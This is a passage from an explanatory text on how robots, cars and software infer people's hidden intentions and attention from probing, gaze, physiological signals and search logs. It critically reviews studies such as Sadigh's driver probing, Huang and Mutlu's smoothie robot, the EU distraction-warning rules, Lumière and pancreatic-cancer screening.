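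Eight licensed drivers aged 21 to 26, all with at least two years of experience, then drove in a 2D simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers asked them to watch the road and avoid collisions in some drives, and to play a game on a mobile phone in others. Across the probing and passive cars, the mean estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 when the driver was attentive and 0.34 when the driver was distracted. The probing car's estimates were higher than the passive car's for attentive drivers and lower for distracted ones.

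The car also acted on what it had learnt. When the driver was distracted, it returned to its own lane in the first scenario and braked less in the second. At the intersection, it stopped and even backed up to make space.

The study is good evidence that a provoked reaction reveals more than an unprovoked one. It is weaker evidence for the planning method, because the passive car gave people so little to react to. At the intersection, it stayed still. A car with a fixed rule to creep forward half a metre might have revealed nearly as much, but the study didn't test one. The reported differences are statistically very strong, but the analysis used many moments from only eight people, all young and all distracted by the same kind of task.

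*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the work, reports that probing also made the car more efficient. It extends the method from driving style to the driver's intentions.

### When the driver changes or the model is wrong

Sadigh and colleagues assumed that the hidden state stays fixed throughout the encounter, which they list as a limitation. They note that a defensive driver might become more aggressive because the car has probed her. Attention is even less stable. A nudge may make a distracted driver look up from her phone, and the car would then conclude that she is distracted just as she starts paying attention.

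They also acknowledge that models of how drivers behave in each hidden state may be hard to obtain and may be inaccurate. For example, if attentive drivers in some city usually hold their speed when another car edges in, each nudge will make the autonomous car more confident that these drivers are distracted.

But passive watching has its own errors, some of which come from the car's influence on the driver. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023) simulated a driver who wanted to travel at 25 metres per second but was following an autonomous car that started at 20. After 50 seconds, the passive car's best estimate of her desired speed was 19.86, because it inferred her desired speed from the speed it was imposing on her. A car that alternated five seconds of watching with five seconds of probing estimated 23.56.

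Another open problem was when the car should stop probing. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, designed a controller that reduces the reward for information as the car's estimate becomes more certain. It also reduces the extra safety margin, so the car keeps a greater distance when its estimate is less certain. In 500 simulated lane merges, the controller succeeded in 94.6 per cent of runs and collided in 1.2 per cent, compared with 86.6 per cent and 3.0 per cent for their reimplementation of the 2018 method.

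In a separate test of simplified versions, a controller with a fixed safety margin had the fewest collisions but ended up with the least information about the other driver. It collided in 0.5 per cent of runs, against 0.9 per cent for the full controller, but took 7.92 seconds on average instead of 5.63. In these simulations, the main benefit of having more information about the driver was less delay. The simulations involved only two vehicles and assumed that the driver's character stays the same throughout the encounter.

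### Critical decision points

The thirty-meal cooking robot of Ghose and colleagues takes a different approach to probing. It tries to bring about a situation in which the person's next step will give the goal away. They call such a situation a critical decision point, and define it by how much the predictions for different goals disagree:

M(s, H) = sum, over all pairs of goals, of D(predicted next action for one goal, predicted next action for the other)

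Here s is the current situation, H is the history of actions so far, and D is any symmetric measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The situation is a critical decision point if M exceeds a chosen threshold. For example, salad and stew share many ingredients, so fetching them is weak evidence of which one the cook plans to make. The critical decision point comes once everything is on the counter and the cook has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan.

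The robot gets the cook to this point by favouring uninformative steps that many recipes need, such as fetching a spoon or collecting water. As these run out, the cook has to do something more specific. The task's rules help, because neither the cook nor the robot may skip a turn. In a real kitchen, the cook could stand back and let the robot finish fetching things.

Ghose and colleagues compared this method with three others in simulation, where an average recipe took 18.7 steps. One adapted the information-gain method from the driving study. Another used critical decision points but did not use the history of the interaction. The third, Bayesian Delegation, updates its beliefs from the person's steps and helps with the most likely meal, without trying to provoke a response. The researchers also cooked two meals with each method on a physical robot, with one of them as the human partner.

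| Method | Extra steps, simulation average | Extra steps, smoothie on the real robot | Extra steps, parfait on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points with history | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Information gain | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Critical decision points without history | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

In simulation, the new method typically made its first correct guess within the first third of the recipe and its last wrong guess around the midpoint.

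The researchers also tested the idea in a game of hide-and-seek between two small wheeled robots. The seeker was autonomous, and one of the researchers again controlled the hider. The hider follows one of several routes but takes evasive action whenever it sees the seeker. A seeker that only chases the hider therefore sees mostly evasion, which reveals little about the route. The new seeker shows itself to drive the hider towards a critical decision point, then moves out of view and watches which way the hider goes. In the physical version, it caught the hider in 27 time steps on average. A seeker that explored at random took 39 steps longer, and one that tried to close the distance took 24 steps longer.

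### What is wrong with information gain?

Ghose and colleagues criticise acting only to gain information as shortsighted. A robot that tries to work out as fast as possible which meal a person is making will take specific steps early on, such as fetching an onion, which are wasted if the person is making a smoothie. They also argue that information gain depends too much on the robot's current beliefs, so the robot may keep exploring where it is uncertain even if nothing there will reveal the person's goal.

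In the driving example, disagreement is the difference between an attentive and an inattentive driver's chances of slowing. It is 0.1 for cruising and 0.7 for nudging, whatever the car believes. The information gain from a nudge depends on the car's belief, falling from 0.40 bits at even odds to 0.02 bits once the car is 99 per cent sure that the driver is attentive. This fall is useful in traffic because it stops the car from testing someone it has already understood, but it becomes a problem if that estimate is wrong. The cooking robot also relied partly on beliefs, since it estimated disagreement by comparing the meals suggested by past steps with those suggested by possible future ones.

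They also object that the method narrows the list of goals whether or not it is converging on the right one. This should rarely matter if the probabilities are accurate, but it matters more when they come from a neural network that may be overconfident, as they did here.

The new robot took 0.70 extra steps, compared with 7.02 for the information-gain robot, but its advantage comes from more than its measure of information. Both robots also had a term for the task. The information-gain robot's term rewarded steps towards the single most likely meal, while the new robot's rewarded steps that suit many meals. The new method did worse when the researchers removed either part of it. They did not test an information-gain robot with the same preference for widely useful steps, which would have been a fairer comparison.

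### Watching someone and experimenting on them

A car that brakes in front of a driver to see what she does is, in ordinary terms, running an experiment on her without her agreement. Simply watching her may reveal things she would rather keep private, but it doesn't interfere with her drive. The eight people in the simulator had at least signed up for a study, and they were in no danger of a collision.

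Such an experiment is also riskiest for the distracted drivers it is meant to detect, because they are more likely than attentive drivers to hit the car instead of braking. The passengers in both cars share the risk without having any say in it.

One defence is that people nudge and test one another in traffic every day, and few would call it research. Edging towards a lane also signals to the other driver that the car is about to move over. The driver can understand this and respond, and the car would have some reason to make the move even if it learnt nothing. This defence is much stronger for the highway nudge and the creep into the intersection than for braking on an open road, which serves only to test the driver behind.

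The car designed by Wang, Lyu and Dolan uses its estimate of the driver's desired speed to influence her. If she seems to want to go fast, it slows down and blocks her until she changes lanes, which the researchers consider better for everyone. She may well be happier in the other lane, but the car has tested and blocked her because of a wish she never expressed.

On the road there is no time to ask for consent, and a warning would change the reaction the car is measuring. In the kitchen the stakes are lower, and the person can ask the robot why it is fetching another spoon. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether drivers accept being probed, and that drivers might not always react well to it. The later driving studies used simulated drivers, so they could not test this either.

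### When people know that the machine is reading them

So far, we have assumed that people act as though nobody is drawing conclusions from their behavior. People who know a robot is doing so may act differently, and they have good reason to if they want it to understand them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats this as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward. That reward depends on what the person wants, which only the person knows.

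In one example, a person wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each, depending on what it has inferred.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples very slightly better. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1.00. If she makes two staples, a robot that assumes she is doing what she likes best will conclude that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. She does best to make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, although someone acting only for herself would do so only at exactly 0.5.

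The robot in this example wrongly believes that she values the two equally, but its mistake works in her favor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach quickly, even if this breaks the robot's assumption that users are pursuing their own reward. They tested the idea in a simulated navigation task with 500 sets of preferences. Robots that watched a teaching demonstration did better than robots that watched an efficient one, and teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderately reliable person (an intermediate β). An algorithm played the human, so the experiment shows that teaching demonstrations help robots but doesn't test how well people teach.

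A driver and an autonomous car competing for the same gap do not share a reward. The 2016 car gave way to distracted drivers, so an attentive driver who knows this can get priority by pretending not to notice the car. Suppose half of attentive drivers do this, slowing only as often as distracted ones. The chance that an attentive driver slows after a nudge then falls from 0.9 to 0.55, and the information gain from 0.40 bits to about 0.10. If a driver holds her speed, the correct probability that she is attentive is now 0.36, but a car with the old behaviour model will still calculate 0.11.

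The hide-and-seek experiment did not test this kind of deception. The hider tried to escape, but it followed a route from the seeker's list and never took a wrong turn to mislead the seeker. A hider that understood critical decision points would know where a wrong turn would mislead the seeker most.

Designers could add bluffing drivers to the car's list of candidates, but the car would still have to decide how to respond to them. If it reliably backs away from anyone who seems distracted, drivers can bluff at almost no risk, but if it sometimes keeps going, it will eventually do so in front of someone who really is looking at a phone.

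## What a person's gaze gives away

The car that edges towards its neighbour has to provoke a reaction because it cannot see the other driver's eyes. A machine that can see a person's eyes can infer their intent sooner. *Predicting user intent through eye gaze for shared autonomy* points out that people look at an object before they begin to reach for it. People also control their eyes much less carefully than their words, so a machine that tracks their gaze may infer things they did not mean to reveal.

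Designers use gaze to infer different hidden states. A robot behind a counter can use it to guess what a customer will order, and a camera system in a car can use it to estimate whether the driver is paying attention to the road.

### Reaching before the order

*Anticipatory Robot Control for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (Huang and Mutlu, 2016) describes a robot arm that serves fruit smoothies. The customer sits across from it with a menu of twelve fruits and asks for five of them aloud, one at a time. Eye-tracking glasses record where the customer looks, and software matches each gaze point to a fruit on the menu. For each fruit, the software then calculates the number of glances, the length of the first glance, and the total length of all glances. It also records which fruit the customer looked at last.

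A support vector machine, a program that learns to classify cases from labelled examples, turns these features into a guess and a confidence score. Huang and Mutlu trained it on 276 exchanges in which one person ordered sandwich ingredients from another. Like the breakfast robot, it is a cue-based system. On the sandwich recordings, it predicted the right ingredient 76 per cent of the time, about 1.8 seconds before the customer spoke.

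The robot plans a movement towards the fruit when its confidence score is above 0.36 and starts to move when the score is above 0.43, going further when the score is higher. The score combines the guesses from the last half-second, with the newest counting most, so one stray glance should not send the arm across the counter. The arm does not pick up a fruit until the customer asks for one.

Twenty-four people ordered one smoothie from this robot and one from a version that waited for each request. The robot guessed 67 of 120 fruits correctly, or 55.8 per cent. Chance would have given between 8 and 12.5 per cent, so the glances were informative, but accuracy was well below 76 per cent. Some of the drop came from eye-tracking errors. In a check before each order, the system correctly identified the item people said they were looking at only 81 per cent of the time.

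Other misses had less to do with the equipment. In 8 of the 53, the customer had not looked at any fruit before speaking. In another 18, the system recorded glances at other fruits but none at the one the customer asked for. The tracker may have missed the glance, or the customer may have decided during the previous request. For the remaining 94 fruits the robot was right 67 times, which is 71 per cent. (Huang and Mutlu give 77.5 per cent for these cases, which does not match their counts.)

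Mistakes were cheap in this task, as the timings show:

| Robot | Delay before it moved towards the right fruit | Time from request to grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Waited for the request | 0.48 s | 8.80 s |
| Anticipated, right guess | 0.05 s | 5.40 s |
| Anticipated, wrong guess or none | 0.52 s | 7.41 s |

The average saving was 2.5 seconds per fruit. Even after a wrong guess, the arm reached the right fruit 1.4 seconds sooner than the arm that waited, partly because 27 of the 53 wrong guesses were for a neighbouring fruit. A robot that moves only part of the way and can turn back can save time even if it often guesses wrong.

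This early result comes from a controlled task. The customers were aged 18 to 32, the robot knew the menu in advance, and everyone had to wear the tracker. Gaze can be less helpful in other tasks. People who steer a robot arm by hand look more often at the arm than at the object they want, and sometimes finish without looking at the object at all.

### Has the customer decided yet?

One of Huang and Mutlu's participants said the robot went for "what my eyes were looking towards before I even made a decision". If so, the participant was still comparing fruits and, like the two people at the doorway, had not yet made a decision for the robot to infer.

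An arm that starts moving towards the mango could also influence the customer to choose it. Customers who followed the arm would then count as successful predictions, even though the robot had partly caused their orders. Newman and Biswas (2020) designed an experiment to test for this influence. Their robot uses a participant's gaze to predict which candy they will choose, then moves either towards that candy or in a way meant to work against the choice. The participant then selects a candy with a button. If people choose differently after the two movements, the robot is influencing their preferences as well as predicting them.

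### A screen that draws the eye

*Info-concierge* (Hirayama, Sumi and colleagues, 2011) describes a large screen designed to help visitors at a research conference choose among fifty posters. The system used gaze to identify interests that people might not have noticed in themselves. Its method, called Mind Probing, presents something, tracks the person's reaction, and infers their interest from it. These presentations are probing actions, like the car's nudge.

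The screen first reads out eight research categories. A visitor can interrupt with "That one", and the system uses the timing to work out which category they mean. In earlier tests with short titles, people interrupted on average 1.2 seconds after the title began, so the system allows for that delay.

Four articles then pop up in the corners of the screen, one after another. People tend to look at things that appear suddenly, and the system uses each jump of the visitor's gaze to calibrate its eye tracker. The articles replace the series of targets that ordinary trackers need a person to stare at, so the system doesn't have to ask the visitor to look at anything.

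For the next fifteen seconds, a pair of cartoon eyes in the middle of the screen looks wherever the visitor looks. Experiments had suggested that this imitation makes people look longer at things that interest them. The system picks the topic that gets the most attention and starts to explain it aloud.

During the explanation, the system keeps changing the articles on display. A visitor absorbed in one article tends to be slow to look away when another changes, and the researchers call the length of this delay "resistance". In their experiments, such timings were better evidence of interest than how long or how often people looked. If the visitor looks away and does not come back within a second, the system moves on to the article they are now looking at.

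At the end of an explanation, the system's cartoon eyes turn to the visitor and its voice asks whether they would like a recommendation. Hirayama and colleagues included this question because they thought gaze reactions alone could not fully establish what a person was interested in.

About 30 people, most of them researchers, visited the demonstration over seven hours, and they typically used the system for about five minutes. Many praised it, although tracking errors and background noise spoilt the interaction for some. Hirayama and colleagues concluded from the trial that the techniques were effective. But they did not report comparing the interests the system inferred with the visitors' actual interests, so the trial is evidence that people liked the system, but not that its inferences were right.

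### From a camera image to a warning

Gaze tracking has since become standard equipment in cars. The EU's Regulation 2019/2144 requires new vehicles to have a system that warns distracted drivers. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023), which sets the technical rules, the requirement applied to new types of vehicle from 7 July 2024 and to all new vehicles from 7 July 2026. It now covers every new passenger car and van, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). In March 2026, a United Nations forum adopted a regulation based on the EU text, listed as UN Regulation 183 in GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025).

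Service Public (2026), the French government's information site, describes a camera behind the steering wheel, though the rules do not prescribe a particular sensor. Carmakers don't have to disclose their list of inputs to anyone but the approval authorities. However, the published design of Info-concierge shows how software can work out gaze direction from an image. It finds the face, locates 45 points on it, and fits a three-dimensional model to those points to get the head's position and rotation. Then it finds the irises. A straight line from the centre of an eyeball through the centre of its iris gives the direction of gaze, which was accurate to about five degrees, or ten centimetres on the screen.

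A car must then work out which part of the cabin the line points to. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) define the zone where a long look must trigger a warning. The zone starts 30 degrees below the driver's eye level and excludes the windscreen and windows, a ten-degree margin around them, and anything more than 55 degrees to the left or right. In a typical car, it includes the driver's lap and the gear lever.

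In the last step, the system times how long the driver's gaze stays in the zone. It must give a warning after 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, and after 6 seconds at speeds from 20 km/h up to 50. Manufacturers may extend either limit by 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions that they have declared in advance. The warning combines a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both.

A car travels 49 metres in 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h, and 126 metres at 130 km/h. A driver doing 49 km/h can look at her lap for 82 metres before the system has to react. The required rule uses no prior and no model of what the driver is trying to do. A long downward look counts as distraction whether the road ahead is empty or full of cyclists, though manufacturers may add warnings that take more into account.

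The annexes also require the system to work without identifying anyone in the vehicle. It may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to function, and only within a closed-loop system. The parent regulation also requires the data to be deleted after processing, as Mail.ru reported in *Новые европейские авто обязали защищать пешеходов и велосипедистов* (2026). The driver can switch the warning off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

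### Looking without attending

A driver going over an argument in her head may face the road for ten minutes and fail to notice a pedestrian directly in front of her. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. The required rule would not detect it, because her gaze never leaves the windscreen. The rule would also not detect a phone held up in front of the windscreen, because the annexes define the zones by their direction from the driver's eyes, not by what she is looking at.

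People can also notice things they aren't looking at directly. A driver reaching for the heater may look down and still notice brake lights at the edge of her vision. A system that warned her after 3.5 seconds would correctly detect that she had looked away but wrongly infer that she wasn't paying attention to the road, although few people would want her to keep looking down.

Repeated short glances are another gap in the EU rule. A preparatory report for the European Commission found that drivers commonly glance back and forth between the road and whatever is distracting them. It cites earlier research that set a threshold of more than two seconds looking away from the road in any six. A driver who looks at her phone for three seconds, at the road for one, and then at the phone again spends at least four of any six seconds looking at the phone. But no single look reaches 3.5 seconds, so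 the EU rule does not require a warning at any speed.

The Commission acknowledges most of these gaps. It limited the current rules to long visual distraction because the technology was immature, and it plans to adopt requirements covering intermittent and cognitive distraction by July 2027.

The systems' error rate is harder to establish. Manufacturers must design them to minimise false alarms in real driving, but the annexes set no maximum rate, and the official spot check measures only missed distraction. A test driver stares at up to fourteen places in the cabin, each at two vehicle speeds. By default, the driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no beard. If the system gives no warning, the testers repeat the measurement up to twice, and the system fails only if it misses all three times.

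This is a lenient test. A system that randomly misses one long glance in five would miss three in a row with probability 0.008, so it would pass all 28 measurements about 80 per cent of the time. The retests are reasonable, since the test driver may not have held the gaze properly. Manufacturers also have to give the authorities evidence from repeated tests with a representative range of drivers. Even so, a buyer can't learn from the rules how often the car will miss a distracted driver or bother an attentive one. False alarms affect safety too, because a driver who finds the warnings annoying can turn them off.

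### Evidence from the driver's wrist

Signals from the rest of the body might show whether a driver is taking in the road when the eyes cannot. Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals*, tested this on public highways. Their car could steer and control its own speed, but the driver had to supervise it. The four drivers were all men who had used the car's software before. Each wore a wristband that measured heart rate, blood volume pulse, skin temperature, movement, and the skin's electrical conductance, which changes with sweating.

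Each session had 16 scenarios, including lane changes, looking away from the road, taking the hands off the wheel and an unexpected event. A co-pilot ran the scenarios and watched for danger. The researchers cut the recordings into 30-second windows, turned the signals in each window into images, and extracted features from these images using a network pre-trained on ordinary pictures. A small classifier then assigned each window to one of four levels of awareness.

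Models trained and tested on the same driver were right 92.68 per cent of the time on average. Models trained on three drivers and tested on the fourth averaged about 54 per cent. Guessing among four equally common levels would give 25 per cent, so some of what the models learned applied to a new driver, but not enough for a safety system. When the training data included the tested driver and two others, accuracy was between 82 and 91 per cent.

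The 92.68 per cent figure is probably too optimistic. A new window began every three seconds, so neighbouring windows shared 27 of their 30 seconds. The researchers divided the windows at random between training and testing, so many test windows must have been nearly identical to training windows, and the model could do well by recognising a particular moment in the drive. A fairer test would train on one journey and test on another. The wristband's motion sensors may also have picked up whether a hand was on the wheel, which varied between scenarios, and a model can use that signal without learning anything about awareness.

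The contrast between drivers is more believable, because those tests kept the unseen driver's data out of training. But the study included only four men, so it cannot show how much drivers differ in general. Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues suggest starting each car with a general model and adapting it to its driver over time. The car would then have to keep a user model, a record of how that driver's body behaves. If two people shared the car, it would also have to determine which of them was driving. Doing this from their bodies would conflict with the EU's ban on identifying people, but the driver could choose a profile from a menu instead.

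### What a glance consents to

A customer might look at the chocolate cake for several seconds and then order fruit salad. She chose to tell the café only her order, but her gaze also reveals that she considered the cake and turned it down, perhaps because of her health or budget. If a robot arm had already started towards the cake because she looked at it, everyone else at the table would know this too.

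Huang and Mutlu's participants had agreed to take part in a study and had put on the glasses themselves. Eight said they preferred the robot that anticipated them, mostly because it seemed efficient. Two preferred the one that waited, and one of them said that the robot's apparent awareness of the participant's gaze felt "kind of freaky". That participant could at least tell what was happening, because the arm's movement revealed the robot's guess.

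Info-concierge used an ordinary camera under the screen, so visitors didn't have to wear a device. Its designers wanted some of the measurement to happen without visitors thinking about it, including the calibration and the first attempts to draw out an interest. Their reason was that too many questions at the start might put people off. They also meant the cartoon eyes to make visitors aware of their own interests. But a visitor who says yes to a recommendation has agreed to hear about more posters, not to the measurements that led to the recommendation.

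Limiting what a system may infer from people's gaze, and what it may keep, protects them more than asking for their consent to be filmed. People who agree to be filmed can hardly avoid glancing at something that suddenly appears, even though they can still choose what to say. They also cannot easily judge what they are agreeing to if they do not know which interests their eyes will reveal.

Drivers have less choice than café customers, since every new car now has the system. The case for it is also stronger, because a distracted driver endangers other people. The Commission estimates that distraction causes 10 to 30 per cent of crashes in Europe. The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* (2026) still calls the camera the most contentious part of the new rules. The same camera could record which shop fronts or passers-by a driver's eyes linger on. A distraction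 warning does not need such a record, so the EU rules do not allow the system to build one up.

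## What queries reveal: help requests and search logs

People type questions deliberately and expect a program to read them. A question can still reveal more than the person meant to say, especially to a system that also has a record of what they did before asking it and what they asked later.

In the 1990s, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research and his colleagues built a program that guessed what help a spreadsheet user needed. About twenty years later, he helped look for early signs of pancreatic cancer in the web searches of millions of people.

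### Guessing what a spreadsheet user needs

*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) first tested whether human experts could work out what people were trying to do by watching their screens. Volunteers worked on tasks in Excel, Microsoft's spreadsheet program, and believed that an experimental help system was following them. In fact, experts in another room watched a copy of the screen and typed the advice. The experts could work out people's goals, but they were usually unsure, and bad advice caused problems because users took it seriously and began trying out the features it mentioned. The experts then thought they had guessed right and gave more of the same advice.

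The sessions also showed that someone may be stuck when they open one menu after another, stop suddenly after a burst of activity, undo what they have just done, or close a dialog box without using it.

The Lumière prototype combined these signs in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. In one part of the network, a user's expertise and the difficulty of the task affect whether the user wants help. Wanting help makes a pause more likely, and so does being distracted.

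Suppose a user has a 0.2 probability of wanting help and, independently, a 0.2 probability of being distracted. The probability of a pause is 0.8 if either or both are true, and 0.1 otherwise. After a pause, the probability that the user wants help rises to 0.45. If the program could detect that the user's phone had just rung, that probability would fall back to 0.2, because a distracted user is equally likely to pause whether or not they want help. Lumière had access only to events inside Excel, so it needed other evidence. If people who want help search through the menus with probability 0.6 and others do so with probability 0.1, a menu search after the pause raises the probability that the user wants help from 0.45 to 0.83.

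Experts supplied the real probabilities. The Excel prototype covered about 40 problems and recognised about 600 terms in typed questions. When a user asked a question, it multiplied the probabilities based on the words by those based on the user's actions, giving each source a weight.

### How old evidence fades

The cooking robots described earlier assume that a person sticks to one meal, so every step counts as evidence until the end. But a spreadsheet user may finish a chart and start on a column of sums, so Horvitz and colleagues reduce the weight of older evidence. For some actions, the experts set a horizon, during which the evidence counts in full, and a half-life, measured by the number of later actions. After the horizon, the probabilities move towards the values they would have if the action had never happened.

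In the example, users who want help search the menu with probability 0.6 and don't search with probability 0.4. For other users, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. If the half-life is ten actions and there is no horizon, then ten actions later the probability assigned to the search is 0.5 for both groups, halfway between each group's two values. The old search then no longer favours either explanation, so the estimated probability that the user wants help drops from 0.83 back to 0.45, provided the pause still counts in full.

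### When to interrupt

Lumière calculated how likely the user was to need each kind of help and, separately, how likely they were to welcome help at that moment. When the second probability passed a threshold, a small window appeared with suggestions. The user could adjust the threshold with a control in the window. If the user ignored the window, it displayed a brief apology and closed, and the program did not offer help again until the needs it ranked most likely had changed.

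The researchers also experimented with weighing the benefits of offering help against the harms. Suppose a useful tip saves one minute and an unwanted one wastes three because the user tries the wrong feature. The program should then offer help only if the probability that the user wants it is above 0.75. It should not offer help after the pause alone, but it should after the pause and the menu search.

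Microsoft released a descendant of the prototype in January 1997 as the Office Assistant, an animated character in Office '97. Horvitz and colleagues list what changed:

| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 40 problems | Up to thousands of goals in each application |
| Actions | Combinations of events over time | A few simple, recent actions |
| User's skill | Estimated and stored between sessions | Not considered |
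| Typed questions | Combined with recent actions | Interpreted from the words alone |
| Help based on the inferred need | Offered unasked above the user's threshold | Given only on request |

The Assistant kept the Bayesian inference and added more information about the current document and view. But if someone had been struggling with a chart and typed "How do I get rid of this?", the Assistant would not have used the most useful clue, their trouble with the chart. Many people remember the Assistant, which often appeared as a paper clip, for interrupting them. According to Horvitz and colleagues, Microsoft left out Lumière's estimate of whether a user wanted help, so that estimate cannot have caused the interruptions. The Assistant's reputation is therefore poor evidence about the original design. There is also little evidence in the design's favour, because the researchers did not report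 how often the prototype guessed right.

### Symptoms in a search history

A help system gets quick feedback because the user either takes the advice or closes the window, but an illness may take months to come to light. Paparrizos, White and Horvitz (2016), in *Screening for Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma Using Signals From Web Search Logs*, studied the most common form of pancreatic cancer, which doctors often find too late to treat. Early symptoms such as back pain and indigestion usually have harmless causes, so patients and doctors may not connect them, though a search engine may have a record of searches for all of them.

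The researchers used logs from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, for English-speaking users in the United States between October 2013 and May 2015. The logs had no names or diagnoses, so the researchers inferred diagnoses from later queries. They found 3,203 people who had written something like "I was just diagnosed with pancreatic cancer". The positive cases were the 1,072 of these who had earlier searched for at least one symptom. The negative cases were 3,025,046 people who had searched for symptoms but never for pancreatic cancer.

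A program learned to distinguish the two groups using each person's searches between the first symptom query and a cut-off at least one week before the diagnostic query. The most informative feature was the number of different symptoms a person had looked up, followed by the share of their searches that concerned health. The order of searches also mattered. People who searched for back pain were less likely to be positive cases, but those who searched for back pain and then for yellowing skin or eyes were more likely. The program also used each person's age and sex, which Bing had itself inferred.

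The program is cue-based, and since its two strongest features reflect how much someone searches about health, it may partly detect worry.

The program scored a random positive case higher than a random negative one about 90 per cent of the time. This doesn't mean 90 per cent of its warnings would be right.

### Ten true alarms and a hundred false ones

The false-positive rate is the share of healthy people whom a test wrongly flags. If 100 in a million people have the cancer, a test that finds 10 per cent of cases flags 10 of them. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, it also flags about 100 healthy people, so only about one warning in eleven is right. At 1 in 100,000, it flags about 10 healthy people, and about half the warnings are right. In both cases, the test misses 90 of the people with the cancer, so the lack of a warning is not reassuring.

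Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The base rate, or how common the disease is, sets the odds at about 1:10,000 before any individual evidence. At the first false-positive rate, a flag is 1,000 times as likely for a sick person as for a healthy one (0.1 divided by 0.0001). That is far stronger evidence than filling a kettle is for making tea, but it raises the odds to only 1:10.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made this calculation for the Bing study in *Can search engine data predict pancreatic cancer?* (2017). For 100,000 users, he counted one true alarm and ten false ones. He objected that calling the false-positive rates "extremely low", as the researchers did, encourages doctors and patients to assume that few of the warnings would be false.

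A stricter threshold also finds fewer cases. The next table applies the study's detection rates to the same hypothetical million. The rates come from 337 positive and 945,394 negative cases whose records went back far enough to test earlier predictions.

| False-positive rate | Cases found 1 week before the diagnostic query | Cases found 21 weeks before | True alarms per million, 1 week before | False alarms per million |
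|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 7.1% | 6.5% | 7 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10.4% | 9.2% | 10 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20.8% | 16.3% | 21 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 36.2% | 32.3% | 36 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 71.8% | 61.4% | 72 | 100,000 |

The results remain good at 21 weeks, which matters because this cancer can go from its first stage to its last in little more than a year. But the figures in the top row are based on very few people. One week before the query, the program found 24 of the 337 cases, with about nine false alarms, so a few more or fewer people would change those figures noticeably.

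For the full set of searchers, Paparrizos and colleagues reported a better balance, with 52 correct detections and 30 false alarms at the strictest rate. But the cancer was more common in their data, which had one positive case for about every 2,800 negative ones. In Columbia University's *An interview with John Paparrizos* (2016), Paparrizos estimated that about 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. At that base rate, the same program would produce about two false alarms for each correct detection. People who look up symptoms may well have the disease more often than average, so the real ratio could fall between these two.

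The way people use search engines also limited detection. Two thirds of those who reported a diagnosis had not searched for any of the listed symptoms beforehand, so the 52 people found were only 1.6 per cent of the 3,203. In interviews for *Acceptability of Sharing Internet Browsing History for Cancer Research*, some people with cancer likewise said they had mostly looked for health information after their diagnosis.

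### Nobody checked the diagnoses

The greater weakness is that no medical records confirmed the diagnoses. Some people who wrote that they had pancreatic cancer may not have had it. Others may have had it but never typed its name, and the study would have counted them as healthy and any warning to them as a false alarm.

Paparrizos and colleagues found that in the weeks after the diagnostic query, more than 40 per cent of the positive cases searched for treatments, often by technical names, and more than 20 per cent searched for related drugs. Among the negative cases, only 0.5 per cent ever searched for treatments and 0.02 per cent for related drugs. Most of the positive cases were therefore probably close to a real diagnosis, though a patient's husband might search for the same things on a shared computer.

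The timing of the diagnosis is uncertain too. A patient may type "I was just diagnosed" weeks after hearing the news, and may have had scans before the diagnosis, so some of the "early" searches could reflect a doctor's suspicions. This is less of a worry for predictions made five months ahead.

Paparrizos described a follow-up that applied the method to people not included in the training data and got similar results. It again used queries as the label, so it tested whether the program could predict what people would type. White and Horvitz (2016), in *Evaluation of the Feasibility of Screening Patients for Early Signs*, also relied on diagnostic queries, this time for lung cancer. Studies in this field often lack confirmed diagnoses. Downing, Tramontozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis*, screened 2,499 articles and rejected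 1,361 at the first stage because they used search data without confirming a diagnosis. They kept 40, and noted that studies linking searches to clinical records tend to be small.

*Using online search activity for earlier detection of gynaecological malignancy* (Barcroft, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) linked women's Google search histories to their hospital records. The researchers asked 844 women whose doctors had referred them to a London hospital with suspected cancer for permission to use their search histories. The analysis included 235 of them, of whom 61 had cancer. The other 174 had harmless conditions, often with similar symptoms, which made them a harder and more realistic comparison group than the general public.

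Using searches up to 60 days before the referral, the model ranked a random woman with cancer above a random woman without it 74 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. The study's headline figure is 82 per cent, but this excludes 82 women who had not searched for any health condition and includes an upward correction for the smaller sample. The researchers tried many time windows, and the best of many results tends to overstate how well a model will perform on new patients. They call for a test on a separate group.

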